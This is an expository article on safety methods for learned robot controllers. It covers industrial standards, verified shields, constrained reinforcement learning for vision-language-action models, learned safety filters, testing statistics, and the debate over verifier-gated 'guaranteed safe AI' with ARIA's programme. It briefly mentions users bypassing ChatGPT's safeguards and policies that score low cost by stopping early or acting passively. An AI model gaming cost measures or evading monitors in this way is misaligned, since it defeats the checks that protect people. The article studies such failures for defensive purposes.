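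The EU's Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. Its Annex I lists the products that an independent body must assess before sale, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The entry does not cover a learned policy that only moves the arm while conventional functions protect people. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep networks out of their safety functions, even where a network would detect people better than a light curtain.

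Legged robots fit these rules badly, because cutting power to a walking robot makes it fall over. Ding and colleagues surrounded a humanoid's workspace with standard safety equipment but could not assign a performance level to the robot's own way of stopping. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard still had no publication date. The article also confirms that changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not delay the Machinery Regulation, so humanoid manufacturers may have to comply with the law before they have a standard to follow.

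### Shields that enforce the standards' limits

A fixed safety zone is simple but stops the robot often. Some researchers have instead built the standards' rules into verified shields that recalculate the danger many times a second. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, did this for speed and separation monitoring. Their learned policy chooses a new target posture for the arm five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second:

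1. It plans one more short step towards the target, followed by a full stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 metres per second.
3. If the robot's path never enters that space, the robot takes the step.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the stop that the shield verified one step earlier.

The robot starts at rest, and each step it takes leaves it with a verified way to stop. By induction, it always comes to rest before the person can touch it. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, with braking as the backup.

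Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. The moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. The arm reached its target about 65% of the time in both cases. In about 10% of the shielded episodes, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which the standard counts as safe. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) also raises the question of what a robot can do if someone runs into it while it stands still.

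In a second test, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy never learned to go around and still hit the person in about a quarter of episodes at the end of training. The shielded policy did learn to go around, presumably because collisions no longer cut its episodes short.

SARA, a later system by Thumm and colleagues, permits contact. It calculates whether the arm could touch the person during the next step or the stop that follows. If so, it checks whether the arm could trap a body part against the table or between two arm segments. It then approves the movement only if the arm's energy stays below the limit for that kind of contact.

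To measure how much different rules limit an arm's movement, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm working in the same space. The table shows how much of its normal movement the arm completed with a blunt gripper.

| Rule | Movement completed | Guarantee under the assumptions of Thumm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
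| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment, without contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| SARA, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA | 92.6% | Yes |

The arm completed less than a tenth of its work under the simplest rule from the standard and about 93% under the most elaborate shield. The tasks favour the shields because people were close to the arm nearly all the time. In a factory cell that someone enters twice a day, the fixed zone would reduce the arm's work very little. The people also moved beside an arm that was switched off. However, the results were similar on a real arm with people working around it, at 93.7% for SARA and 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment.

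Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, using four gripper shapes and the settings for five body parts. None of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. SARA restricts only the first impact, so they added a force sensor that made the arm react within a tenth of a second and stop pressing.

SARA's guarantee depends on more assumptions than a light curtain's. A motion-tracking system must report the person's position within a known error and delay, and the shield needs a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone. The guarantee also assumes that people do not move into a painful contact. If the gripper moves at 0.42 metres per second and a person's hand meets it at 1 metre per second, the impact speed is more than three times what it would be with a still hand, and the impact energy is about eleven times as high. The paper calls SARA certifiable,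 but certification would also require failure rates for the tracking system and the computer, which the theorem does not provide.

Barrier filters can serve the same purpose. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies them to the new edition of the standard. In *ContactRL* (2025), a real robot arm running a learned policy behind a barrier filter took small objects from people's hands. In 95% of 360 handovers with twelve people, the force stayed below 7 newtons, a limit for comfort rather than injury.

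### Hot tea, knives and falling plates

ISO 10218 would not apply to the arm at the dining table, because the scope of its second part excludes household products and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). Even in factories, the standard leaves out hazards from processing food and from loads that are themselves dangerous, such as acids or molten metal. Engineers have to find other standards for these hazards or assess the risks themselves.

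The same functions could protect people at home from being struck by the arm, but they do little about the hazards of what it carries. Like barrier filters, they would let it carry a cup of hot tea over someone's lap. If the person then leans forward and triggers a protective stop, the arm may halt with the cup tilted and keep pouring tea onto their legs, even though the function worked as designed.

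The permitted contact energy depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. For a trapped hand, the limit is about 24 times lower for an edge than for a blunt gripper. Engineers normally choose the limit when they fit a tool, but a VLA can pick up a knife on its own, and a safety function that ignores the policy will keep using the limit for an empty gripper. Engineers could assume the sharpest object at all times, but then the arm would have to move very slowly whenever it might trap someone.

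The energy limits also apply only to the moving arm, not to an object it drops. A 3 kg stack of plates that falls 30 cm onto a hand delivers about 8.8 joules, 18 times the limit for a blunt contact. The new edition of ISO 10218 requires a safe normal stop, for example one that does not accidentally release the load. However, a policy can also command the gripper to open at the wrong moment, and a limit on the arm's speed will not prevent that.

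Engineers could add a safety function that keeps the gripper closed unless the plates are resting on a surface. A force sensor in the wrist might be enough to detect this, so the function could stay simple. Preventing the arm from carrying tea over someone's lap is harder, because the function has to recognise the tea and locate the lap. It would probably need a camera and a neural network, and the engineers would have to show how often that network is wrong.

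## Safety learned in training and shown by testing

Some hazards are easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to describe in a formula. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Whether sweets fall out depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie and where the gripper pinches the bag. The robot's cameras cannot measure most of this, and engineers have no practical equations for how it changes, but anyone can tell from a photograph of the table whether sweets have spilled.

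One camp wants robots to learn safety from examples and developers to measure the result. It argues that a policy that avoids danger by itself needs less correction. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to run past the other. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the team added a safety filter to policies that had trained without one, the share of games without violations rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points. Those policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. A policy that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, while none of the others won more than 56%.

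Correcting a command after the network has produced it can also result in fewer completed tasks than correcting it earlier. AEGIS, a barrier filter for VLAs, corrects finished commands. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a method that corrects the movement while the network is still generating it. In simulation, this method completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS, and avoided slightly more collisions. Both results favour building safety into the policy's behaviour, but neither shows that the filter is unnecessary.

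### Rewards with a limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the robot a cost as well as a reward. Each violation usually adds 1 to the cost. The goal is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit. Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. They train the policy to maximise J(π) − λ·C(π), and from time to time they update the weight:

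λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and violations become more expensive. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ falls and the task counts for more. Designers therefore choose an acceptable amount of harm and don't have to guess how many points a broken glass is worth.

The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the cost counts the time steps in which the arm at the dining table touches someone, and the limit d is 1 per run. An arm that brushes a sleeve for one step in every run meets the limit, but so does an arm that touches nobody in 99 runs and presses on someone's hand for 100 steps in the next.

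A very low limit would help. Since this cost is always a whole number, the probability of any contact in a run cannot exceed the average cost, so an average of 0.001 would mean contact in at most one run in a thousand. But training has to achieve that average, and the policy has to maintain it outside training. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy can stay within its limit against the opponents it trained with but exceed it against a new one.

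### SafeVLA and ShieldVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a VLA that controls a simulated household robot. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both. The team drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and deliberately included five kinds of hazard in training: tight corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, fragile objects close together, precariously placed objects such as a knife on a table edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

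The cost limit was 20% of the robot's cost under FLaRe, a training method that rewards only success. For finding objects, this allowed about 2.3 violations per run, far too many for the limit to put any bound on the probability of a run without violations.

| Task | Success with FLaRe | Success with SafeVLA | Violations per run with FLaRe | Violations per run with SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
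| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | about 8 |

Violations fell by 83.6% across the three tasks combined, and success rose slightly. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty had more violations and succeeded less often than SafeVLA on every task. When instructions were practically impossible to carry out, SafeVLA averaged only 2.2 violations, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

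When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple single rooms without hazards, violations in the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run, and success fell to 64.5%. A developer who leaves a hazard out of the training scenes therefore has much the same problem as an engineer who leaves it out of a specification. The team also reports that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10, but the average cost rose to 15.3 when they changed the colours of objects in the combined task, so some of those runs must have exceeded 10. The policy also avoided obstacles on a real two-armed robot, but the team gives no failure rate.

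*VLSA* (2025), the paper that introduced AEGIS, argues that this kind of retraining takes a lot of resources and treats safety as a soft objective. The average of eight violations per run supports the second criticism.

Low costs can also be misleading. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a run may have a low cost because it ended before the robot reached its goal. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues tested their robots against a human, one policy trained by constrained reinforcement learning committed no violations in ten rounds as a defender, but it walked passively across the field and never held off the attacker.

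*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) improves on SafeVLA by training only for task reward where a second network, called a critic, rates the policy's action as safe, and only for safety elsewhere, instead of trading the two against each other everywhere. The critic estimates how low the safety margin will fall if the robot acts as safely as possible from the next step on. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the same kind of quantity on a grid. A vision-language model supplies the critic's training data by scoring images on specific questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. After training, the VLA runs without the critic.

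In five simulated environments, robots using ShieldVLA reached the goal without a violation more often than those using SafeVLA, by an average of 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but their figures for the individual environments give 47% when averaged and 55% when pooled. When they used the same critic as an ordinary penalty in one environment, the success rate dropped from 54% to 33%, so the switching itself seems to matter. Even with ShieldVLA, the robot completed the combined finding and picking task without a violation only 49% of the time. Nobody has yet validated the method on a physical robot.

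### Filters that learn from images

Developers can also keep a filter at run time and learn its parts from data. They begin with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change. A typical learned filter works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, z.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a proposed action.
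3. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier learns a danger score ℓ(z) that is negative for failures.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces a value V(z), the lowest score that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible, and a backup policy that tries to act that way.
5. While the robot works, the filter allows the policy's action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise the backup takes over.

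The value should satisfy the same recursion as in classical reachability, but without an opponent. World models are also useful for training policies. In *SafeDojo* (2026), a VLA practises inside a learned video model that predicts collision risk, so its mistakes cause no physical damage.

The first filters of this kind prevented spills from the bag of sweets mainly by keeping the arm from lifting it. According to Nakamura and colleagues, a classifier's score barely changes until failure, then jumps, so the filter cannot use it to compare the safety of different actions. They trained the score to change gradually between safe and failed images. They also trained the value on movements that the task policy would make, because the backup's cautious movements had provided little information about lifting bags. Their filter could then choose an acceptable action close to the policy's proposal,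 as a barrier filter does.

On a real arm, the unfiltered policy spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in the rest. A filter that switched to the backup prevented every spill but left the success rate at 38%. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%. No spills in 60 trials is compatible with a spill rate of up to 4.9%. In 20 of those trials, the bag started in a position from which the unfiltered policy never spilled. The 40 harder trials alone are compatible with a spill rate of up to 7.2%.

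Filters that cover more situations have so far been much less reliable. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". They tested it in simulation on controllers that ignored the rule. The filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46% in a grasping task and from 84% to 72% in a wiping task. Task success also fell, from 100% to 40% in grasping and from 62% to 6% in wiping. When they gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, the robot still collided in 46% of the grasping runs, so poor vision cannot be the only cause of the collisions.

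They also asked eleven vision-language models to recognise failures in images, since such models could replace human labelling. The best caught 56.4% of failures. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Tayal and Nambi used to score images for ShieldVLA, missed all 250 failures. Tayal and Nambi asked it narrower questions and calibrated its answers against known outcomes, which may be why it was useful to them.

In *CrossSafe* (2026), the same three researchers shared a filter among five simulated two-armed robots. The robots followed a planner that had no information about an obstacle in their way. The filter lowered the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots included in its training, and to 49.8% on robots that were not. When the researchers left a robot called Piper out of training, the filter raised its collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to install the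 filter on a new robot without further tests.

### What remains of the guarantee

A classical reachability proof needs a model that covers the robot's real motion, a score that is negative in every unsafe state, and a value that satisfies the recursion in every state. If these premises hold, the backup can keep the robot safe starting from any state where the value is not negative. This remains true when neural networks supply the model, score, value and backup. But, as with learned barriers, training covers only a finite sample of states, so nobody has shown that the premises hold in all of them. There is therefore no proof that a safe action always remains available, and the backup may fail when the robot needs it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the learned parts preclude formal guarantees, and CrossSafe has none either.

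In their work on four-legged robots, Wu and colleagues base their theory on a perfect filter, which would keep a robot safe from any state in the safe set whatever its opponent did. With the learned filter, their best policy still committed a violation in 10% of simulated games. Against a human, it committed one in two of ten rounds as attacker and one of ten as defender.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter can distinguish only what its encoder preserves, so no value function can detect failures that depend on information the encoder discards. If the encoder keeps the position of a cup but discards the steam above it, the value function gives hot tea and cold tea the same score.

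Errors in the world model can be hard to detect because the value function learned from the same wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. Two existing filters missed the error, and the car crashed with each of them. One measures disagreement among several prediction networks, but the networks agreed on the wrong prediction. The other compares the value with the target used to train it. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image, and it becomes more cautious as the difference grows. With this filter, the car steered away in time. The method can react only after predictions have begun to fail, and Cao and Bansal say it provides no formal safety guarantee.

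### How many hours without a failure

Without a proof, developers have to bound the risk by testing. The 3/N rule for runs without harm can also be applied to hours of testing. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate, T hours without one give a 95% confidence upper bound on that rate of −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T, failures per hour.

The industrial limit for a safety function with a single channel is 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing that a learned filter meets this limit would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need about 770 years, and a thousand robots a little over nine months. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 10.7 million hours. Strictly speaking, retraining the network would restart the count.

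Developers can save time by testing only the dangerous moments. If someone reaches in front of the arm once an hour and each such moment takes a minute to stage, they could cover 6.8 million hours' worth in about 113,000 hours. But they would have to know which moments are dangerous, and the staged moments would have to resemble real ones. Simulated hours are easier to accumulate, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator. For now, the main obstacle for the learned systems described here is that tests have found violations in a large share of runs, which a few dozen runs are enough to show.

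### Conformal prediction and changed behaviour

Conformal prediction uses test data to decide how far to trust a network. Suppose engineers record 99 runs at the dining table and, for each run, note the camera system's largest error in estimating the hand's position. Suppose the 95th smallest of these errors is 3 cm. In the next run, the largest error will be at most 3 cm with a probability of at least 95%, and a barrier filter could enlarge its keep-out zone by that amount.

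If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the error has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With n calibration runs and a permitted failure probability α, engineers take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors.

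Ruling out rare failures still takes many calibration runs, at least 9,999 for a failure probability of one in ten thousand. That probability is also an average over all runs, so the 3 cm margin could fail much more often for people wearing gloves if few of the recorded runs included gloves.

A robot can break the exchangeability assumption through its own behaviour. Suppose the engineers recorded their runs with the filter switched off, when the arm took the direct route to the plates. With the filter on, the arm swings wide or backs away, and its elbow may come between the camera and the person's hand. Errors along this route could exceed 3 cm, and no calibration run included it. The person may also act differently, perhaps by reaching past an arm that has paused. Cao and Bansal say their own method has this weakness, because the calibration data may not include the filter's recovery movements.

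The filter adjusts its margin at each step using adaptive conformal inference, which tends to widen the margin after a prediction error exceeds it and narrow it otherwise. This keeps the long-run share of errors outside the margin close to a chosen target, even if conditions change. On the real arm, the target was 20% and the filter ran 15 times a second, so about three predictions a second could fall outside the margin. The method does not prevent these errors from occurring together as a hand approaches.

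Cao and Bansal also cap the margin to keep the filter from becoming too cautious, and their guarantee for this version again requires runs that resemble the calibration data. With the settings for the real arm, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the share of predictions outside the margin is at most 45% plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. A prediction outside the margin does not necessarily cause an accident, but a guarantee this loose provides little assurance of safety.

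The filter still performed well in the tests. The team replayed recordings of the arm's failed attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With camera images two thirds of a second out of date, the filter prevented failure in twice as many of these attempts as the best competing method. Engineers who want a firmer estimate of the failure rate can fix the margin, switch the filter on and count failures in new runs, where the 3/N rule applies again.

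## The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Testing alone would take millions of hours to show that a learned filter is as reliable as an industrial safety function. A proof covers every state in its model, including states no tester would think to try. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* bases its general case for verified safety layers on this difference. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of AI for safety-critical work should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

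They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The example shows that models can make structures much safer. But engineers know the lower failure rate from counting collapsed bridges, and they add generous safety margins because they don't fully trust their calculations.

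### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The term is broader here than it was for learned filters and includes equations written by hand. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. The AI's output reaches the world only after it passes the verifier, so the AI can remain a black box. Shields and barrier filters are small examples of this design.

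Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table applies some of their levels to the arm at the dining table.

| Part | A low level | A level within reach for the arm | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of movement and braking that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the rule has to hold in every possible world |
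| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in English, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: a hand-written limit, such as ten centimetres between gripper and hand | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The barrier that subtracts the arm's braking distance could reach level 10 for the verifier, since its proof takes only a few lines. The model could even reach level 5 if the claim is modest enough. "The software never commands more than 0.25 metres per second" can be true whatever happens in the kitchen, but it doesn't establish whether a hand is in the way. A high level in one part also cannot make up for a low level in another. Engineers learn little about the arm from a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody has inspected.

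The specification is the ambitious part of the proposal. To go from "ten centimetres" to "nobody comes to harm", the model would have to include hot tea, skin and how people react when startled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The model covers the layouts of homes and the robot's constraints, but the example does not define harm. The paper's self-driving car example is more concrete. It includes a ranked book of rules, monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that only has to meet a smaller set of rules.

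### The case against

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification and thinks that its advocates in AI safety promise too much. *Formal Verification is Overrated* begins with the objection that nobody can verify a network with billions of weights. Safety layers avoid this problem by leaving the policy unverified, although it returns if a network also has to find the person's hand. The objections to proofs about the physical world go further. Put together, the sceptics' argument runs roughly as follows:

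1. A proof is about symbols. It shows what follows from a set of written rules, and it applies to a machine only as far as the machine follows them.
2. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world that a computer could work through, least of all for living things.
3. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs starting conditions, and nobody can measure a person's body or brain in enough detail.
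4. Proofs can therefore provide guarantees only about rough approximations of the world, over short periods.

The gap can be very large in biology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells.

Both sides accept the first premise. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof depends on a property, a model, a set of assumptions and a match between the formal description and the deployed system. The paper treats these limits as "the conditions under which formal evidence is meaningful". When the arm carried a stack of plates, it could no longer stop in time. Its proof was still valid, but the model no longer matched the arm. The two sides disagree about whether the second and third premises lead to the conclusion.

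### Models that allow too much

Defenders reply that a model only has to include what will happen among the behaviours it permits, not predict it. A model that permits everything the real system can do, and some things it can't, is called a sound over-approximation. If the robot is safe under every behaviour that such a model permits, it is also safe under whatever the real system does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, using a set of possible behaviours instead of a theory of what they want.

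Thumm and Althoff's shield for a robot arm already worked like this. It used no model of why a person reaches for a wrench, only the assumption that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. The same idea answers much of the third premise. If a camera can locate the hand to within 5 cm, the calculation can start from every position in that range. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small range of starting points soon spreads to almost every possible state, but the calculation for an arm that can stop in half a second doesn't need to extend that far ahead.

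It is hard to choose limits that are both true and useful. At 0.8 metres per second, the toy arm needs half a second and 24 cm to stop. A hand moving at the assumed limit of 2 metres per second travels a metre in that time. To keep 10 cm between them, the arm has to begin stopping when the hand is 1.34 metres away. But someone lunging to catch a falling glass might move faster than 2 metres per second, which would make the model unsound. Raising the limit to 4 metres per second covers the lunge but increases the distance to 2.34 metres, which is further than most people sit from their plates.

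A sound over-approximation can still rule out every useful action. Designers can avoid this by changing the specification. SARA, for example, permits gentle contact, and the robot arm kept most of its normal movement even close to people. This is good evidence that useful guarantees near people are possible, at least for one kind of injury and as long as people do not move into a painful contact themselves.

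### An arm in a cell and an arm at the table

For an arm in a fenced factory cell, the second and third premises hardly apply. The rules that matter concern motors and brakes, which engineers understand well, and joint sensors measure the starting conditions accurately. The proof doesn't need a model of human behaviour, because the fence keeps people out and the light curtain stops the arm if someone enters. The first premise still applies, because brakes wear and someone may install a different gripper from the one in the proof. Factories deal with this by inspecting equipment and measuring stopping distances, so a proof adds to work they already have to do.

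All three premises apply at the dining table, though unevenly. Engineers can measure how fast the arm brakes with each stack of plates. They can set a cautious limit on how fast a hand moves, though this makes the robot somewhat less useful. They have much less evidence to work from if the specification mentions scalds, because these depend on how tea splashes and what the person is wearing.

Proofs need the strongest premises in open-ended settings. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds points out that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, lists the narrower goal of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet this goal by checking each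 order against a list, without simulating a human body, but the biologists who write the list would have to know which sequences are dangerous. Similarly, a proof about a ten-centimetre limit covers only the distance, and people have to judge separately whether ten centimetres is enough.

### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds says of the three-part design that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time thinking directly about what could go wrong.

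Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that any way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it helps when the assumption is a number that an engineer can measure quickly, such as a braking rate. It helps less with assumptions that nobody thought to write down. A trial with a real person and a real cup of tea can reveal a hazard missing from the model.

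A second reply is less convincing for robots. Dalrymple and colleagues write that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a robot arm can knock over a glass without predicting anything, so the danger it poses is no evidence that anyone could model it well.

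They also argue that a guarantee can be a probability rather than a certainty, and that it can include the chance that the model is wrong. In their simplest example, the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, so a robot with a proof covering n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Clearing the table in ten minutes, at ten steps a second, takes 6,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee permits a failure in about 0.6% of clearings, or 60 in 10,000. Reducing this to 1 in 10,000 would require an ε of about 1.7 in a hundred million.

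Engineers cannot get ε from a theorem. If they had to establish it by counting steps in which the model held, they would need about 180 million steps without an exception, which is 5,000 hours or 30,000 clearings. Testing the whole robot without any proof would take the same number of clean runs, so by this count the proof saves no testing the first time.

Testing a proof's assumptions separately may save a lot of work later. Engineers can test the brakes on a bench and record people's hands at tables with no robot nearby, so nobody is at risk while they collect the evidence. The results also stay valid when the company retrains the policy, provided that people move the same way around the retrained robot, whereas engineers would have to repeat tests of the whole robot.

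Monitoring can reduce the remaining risk. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking at run time whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if it doesn't. A monitor could work out the weight of the plates from how hard the arm's motors work to lift them, and lower the speed limit before the arm moves towards anyone. Detecting the weight only when the arm braked too slowly would be too late. Sceptics can fairly say that an unconditional guarantee would make such a monitor unnecessary, but few engineers would build the robot without a monitor.

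### Undecidable problems and systems built for checking

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A verifier that could always correctly determine whether a robot's controller is safe would solve this problem. For any program P, an engineer could build a controller that keeps the arm still while P runs and swings it at the person if P ever halts. This controller is unsafe exactly when P halts, so checking its safety would also determine whether P halts. Therefore, no such verifier can exist.

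The theorem rules out a verifier that works for every possible controller, but it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular one, especially one designed to be easy to verify. A shield's model has finitely many states, so the procedure that marks dangerous states always stops. A barrier filter checks one proposed command against one inequality, without analysing the policy's program. If the policy misses its deadline, a fallback takes over.

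A verifier may also return "don't know", which engineers can treat as a rejection. They rely on this for models that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, because safety is undecidable for many of them. Finding a barrier function proves such a system safe, but failing to find one doesn't prove it unsafe. Undecidability therefore makes verification less useful, because engineers will sometimes reject a safe controller, but it doesn't make an accepted one less safe.

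Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a weaker limit, which applies to systems that verify their own behaviour. Even simplified forms of this task are NP-complete, so a computer can solve them in principle, but every known method can take impractically long on large problems. This is a reason to keep the checker small and outside the policy, as safety layers do. Young also recommends physically engineered limits that hold whatever state the software is in. For the arm, that could mean motors too weak to injure anyone, an idea that functional-safety engineers would recognise.

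### What cheaper proofs change

Sceptics also had a practical argument, because verifying a modest program used to take specialists years. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the verification company Theorem, also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

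A proof can be too long for anyone to read, but people don't have to read it because a program can check it. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People can therefore trust a checked proof even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it.

The theorem about barrier functions covers the equations but not the program that solves them 2,000 times a second, which may contain bugs. An AI could prove that the compiled program does what the equations require. It could also search for barriers that people can't derive by hand. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes training neural networks as certificates of safety, with AI doing the search and a small trusted checker confirming the result. And if a new proof takes little effort, engineers can produce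 one for every gripper and every load, which would have caught the problem with the plates.

The braking rate in the proof still has to come from a real brake. In the hypothetical tally of injuries at the dining table, perfect proofs would prevent at most 1 of the 29, because the others came from failed assumptions and hazards that no one had written down.

People who verify software have run into the same limit. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but say that such a run does not yet show that the code is correct. They add that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification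 is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but finds that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with the bottleneck by drafting models as readable programs, or by finding situations in which two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can decide which one they meant. Some sceptics expected AI to provide major help with verification only once it far surpassed human experts. That was too pessimistic for proofs about software, but there is not yet a comparable success for models of people at a dining table.

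### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the approach on physical systems through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to show that powerful AI could manage systems such as power grids through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first round of applications and planned a second round of £8.4 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would take part.

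The second round never opened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Because ordinary models would probably soon have the necessary skills, ARIA dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved £18 million into general tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

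As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, but no demonstration on a robot. Projects from the first round will continue to their planned end. The team on one of them has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled their work mathematically. Ammann's plan mentions "Robotics in human environments" only in an appendix of possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

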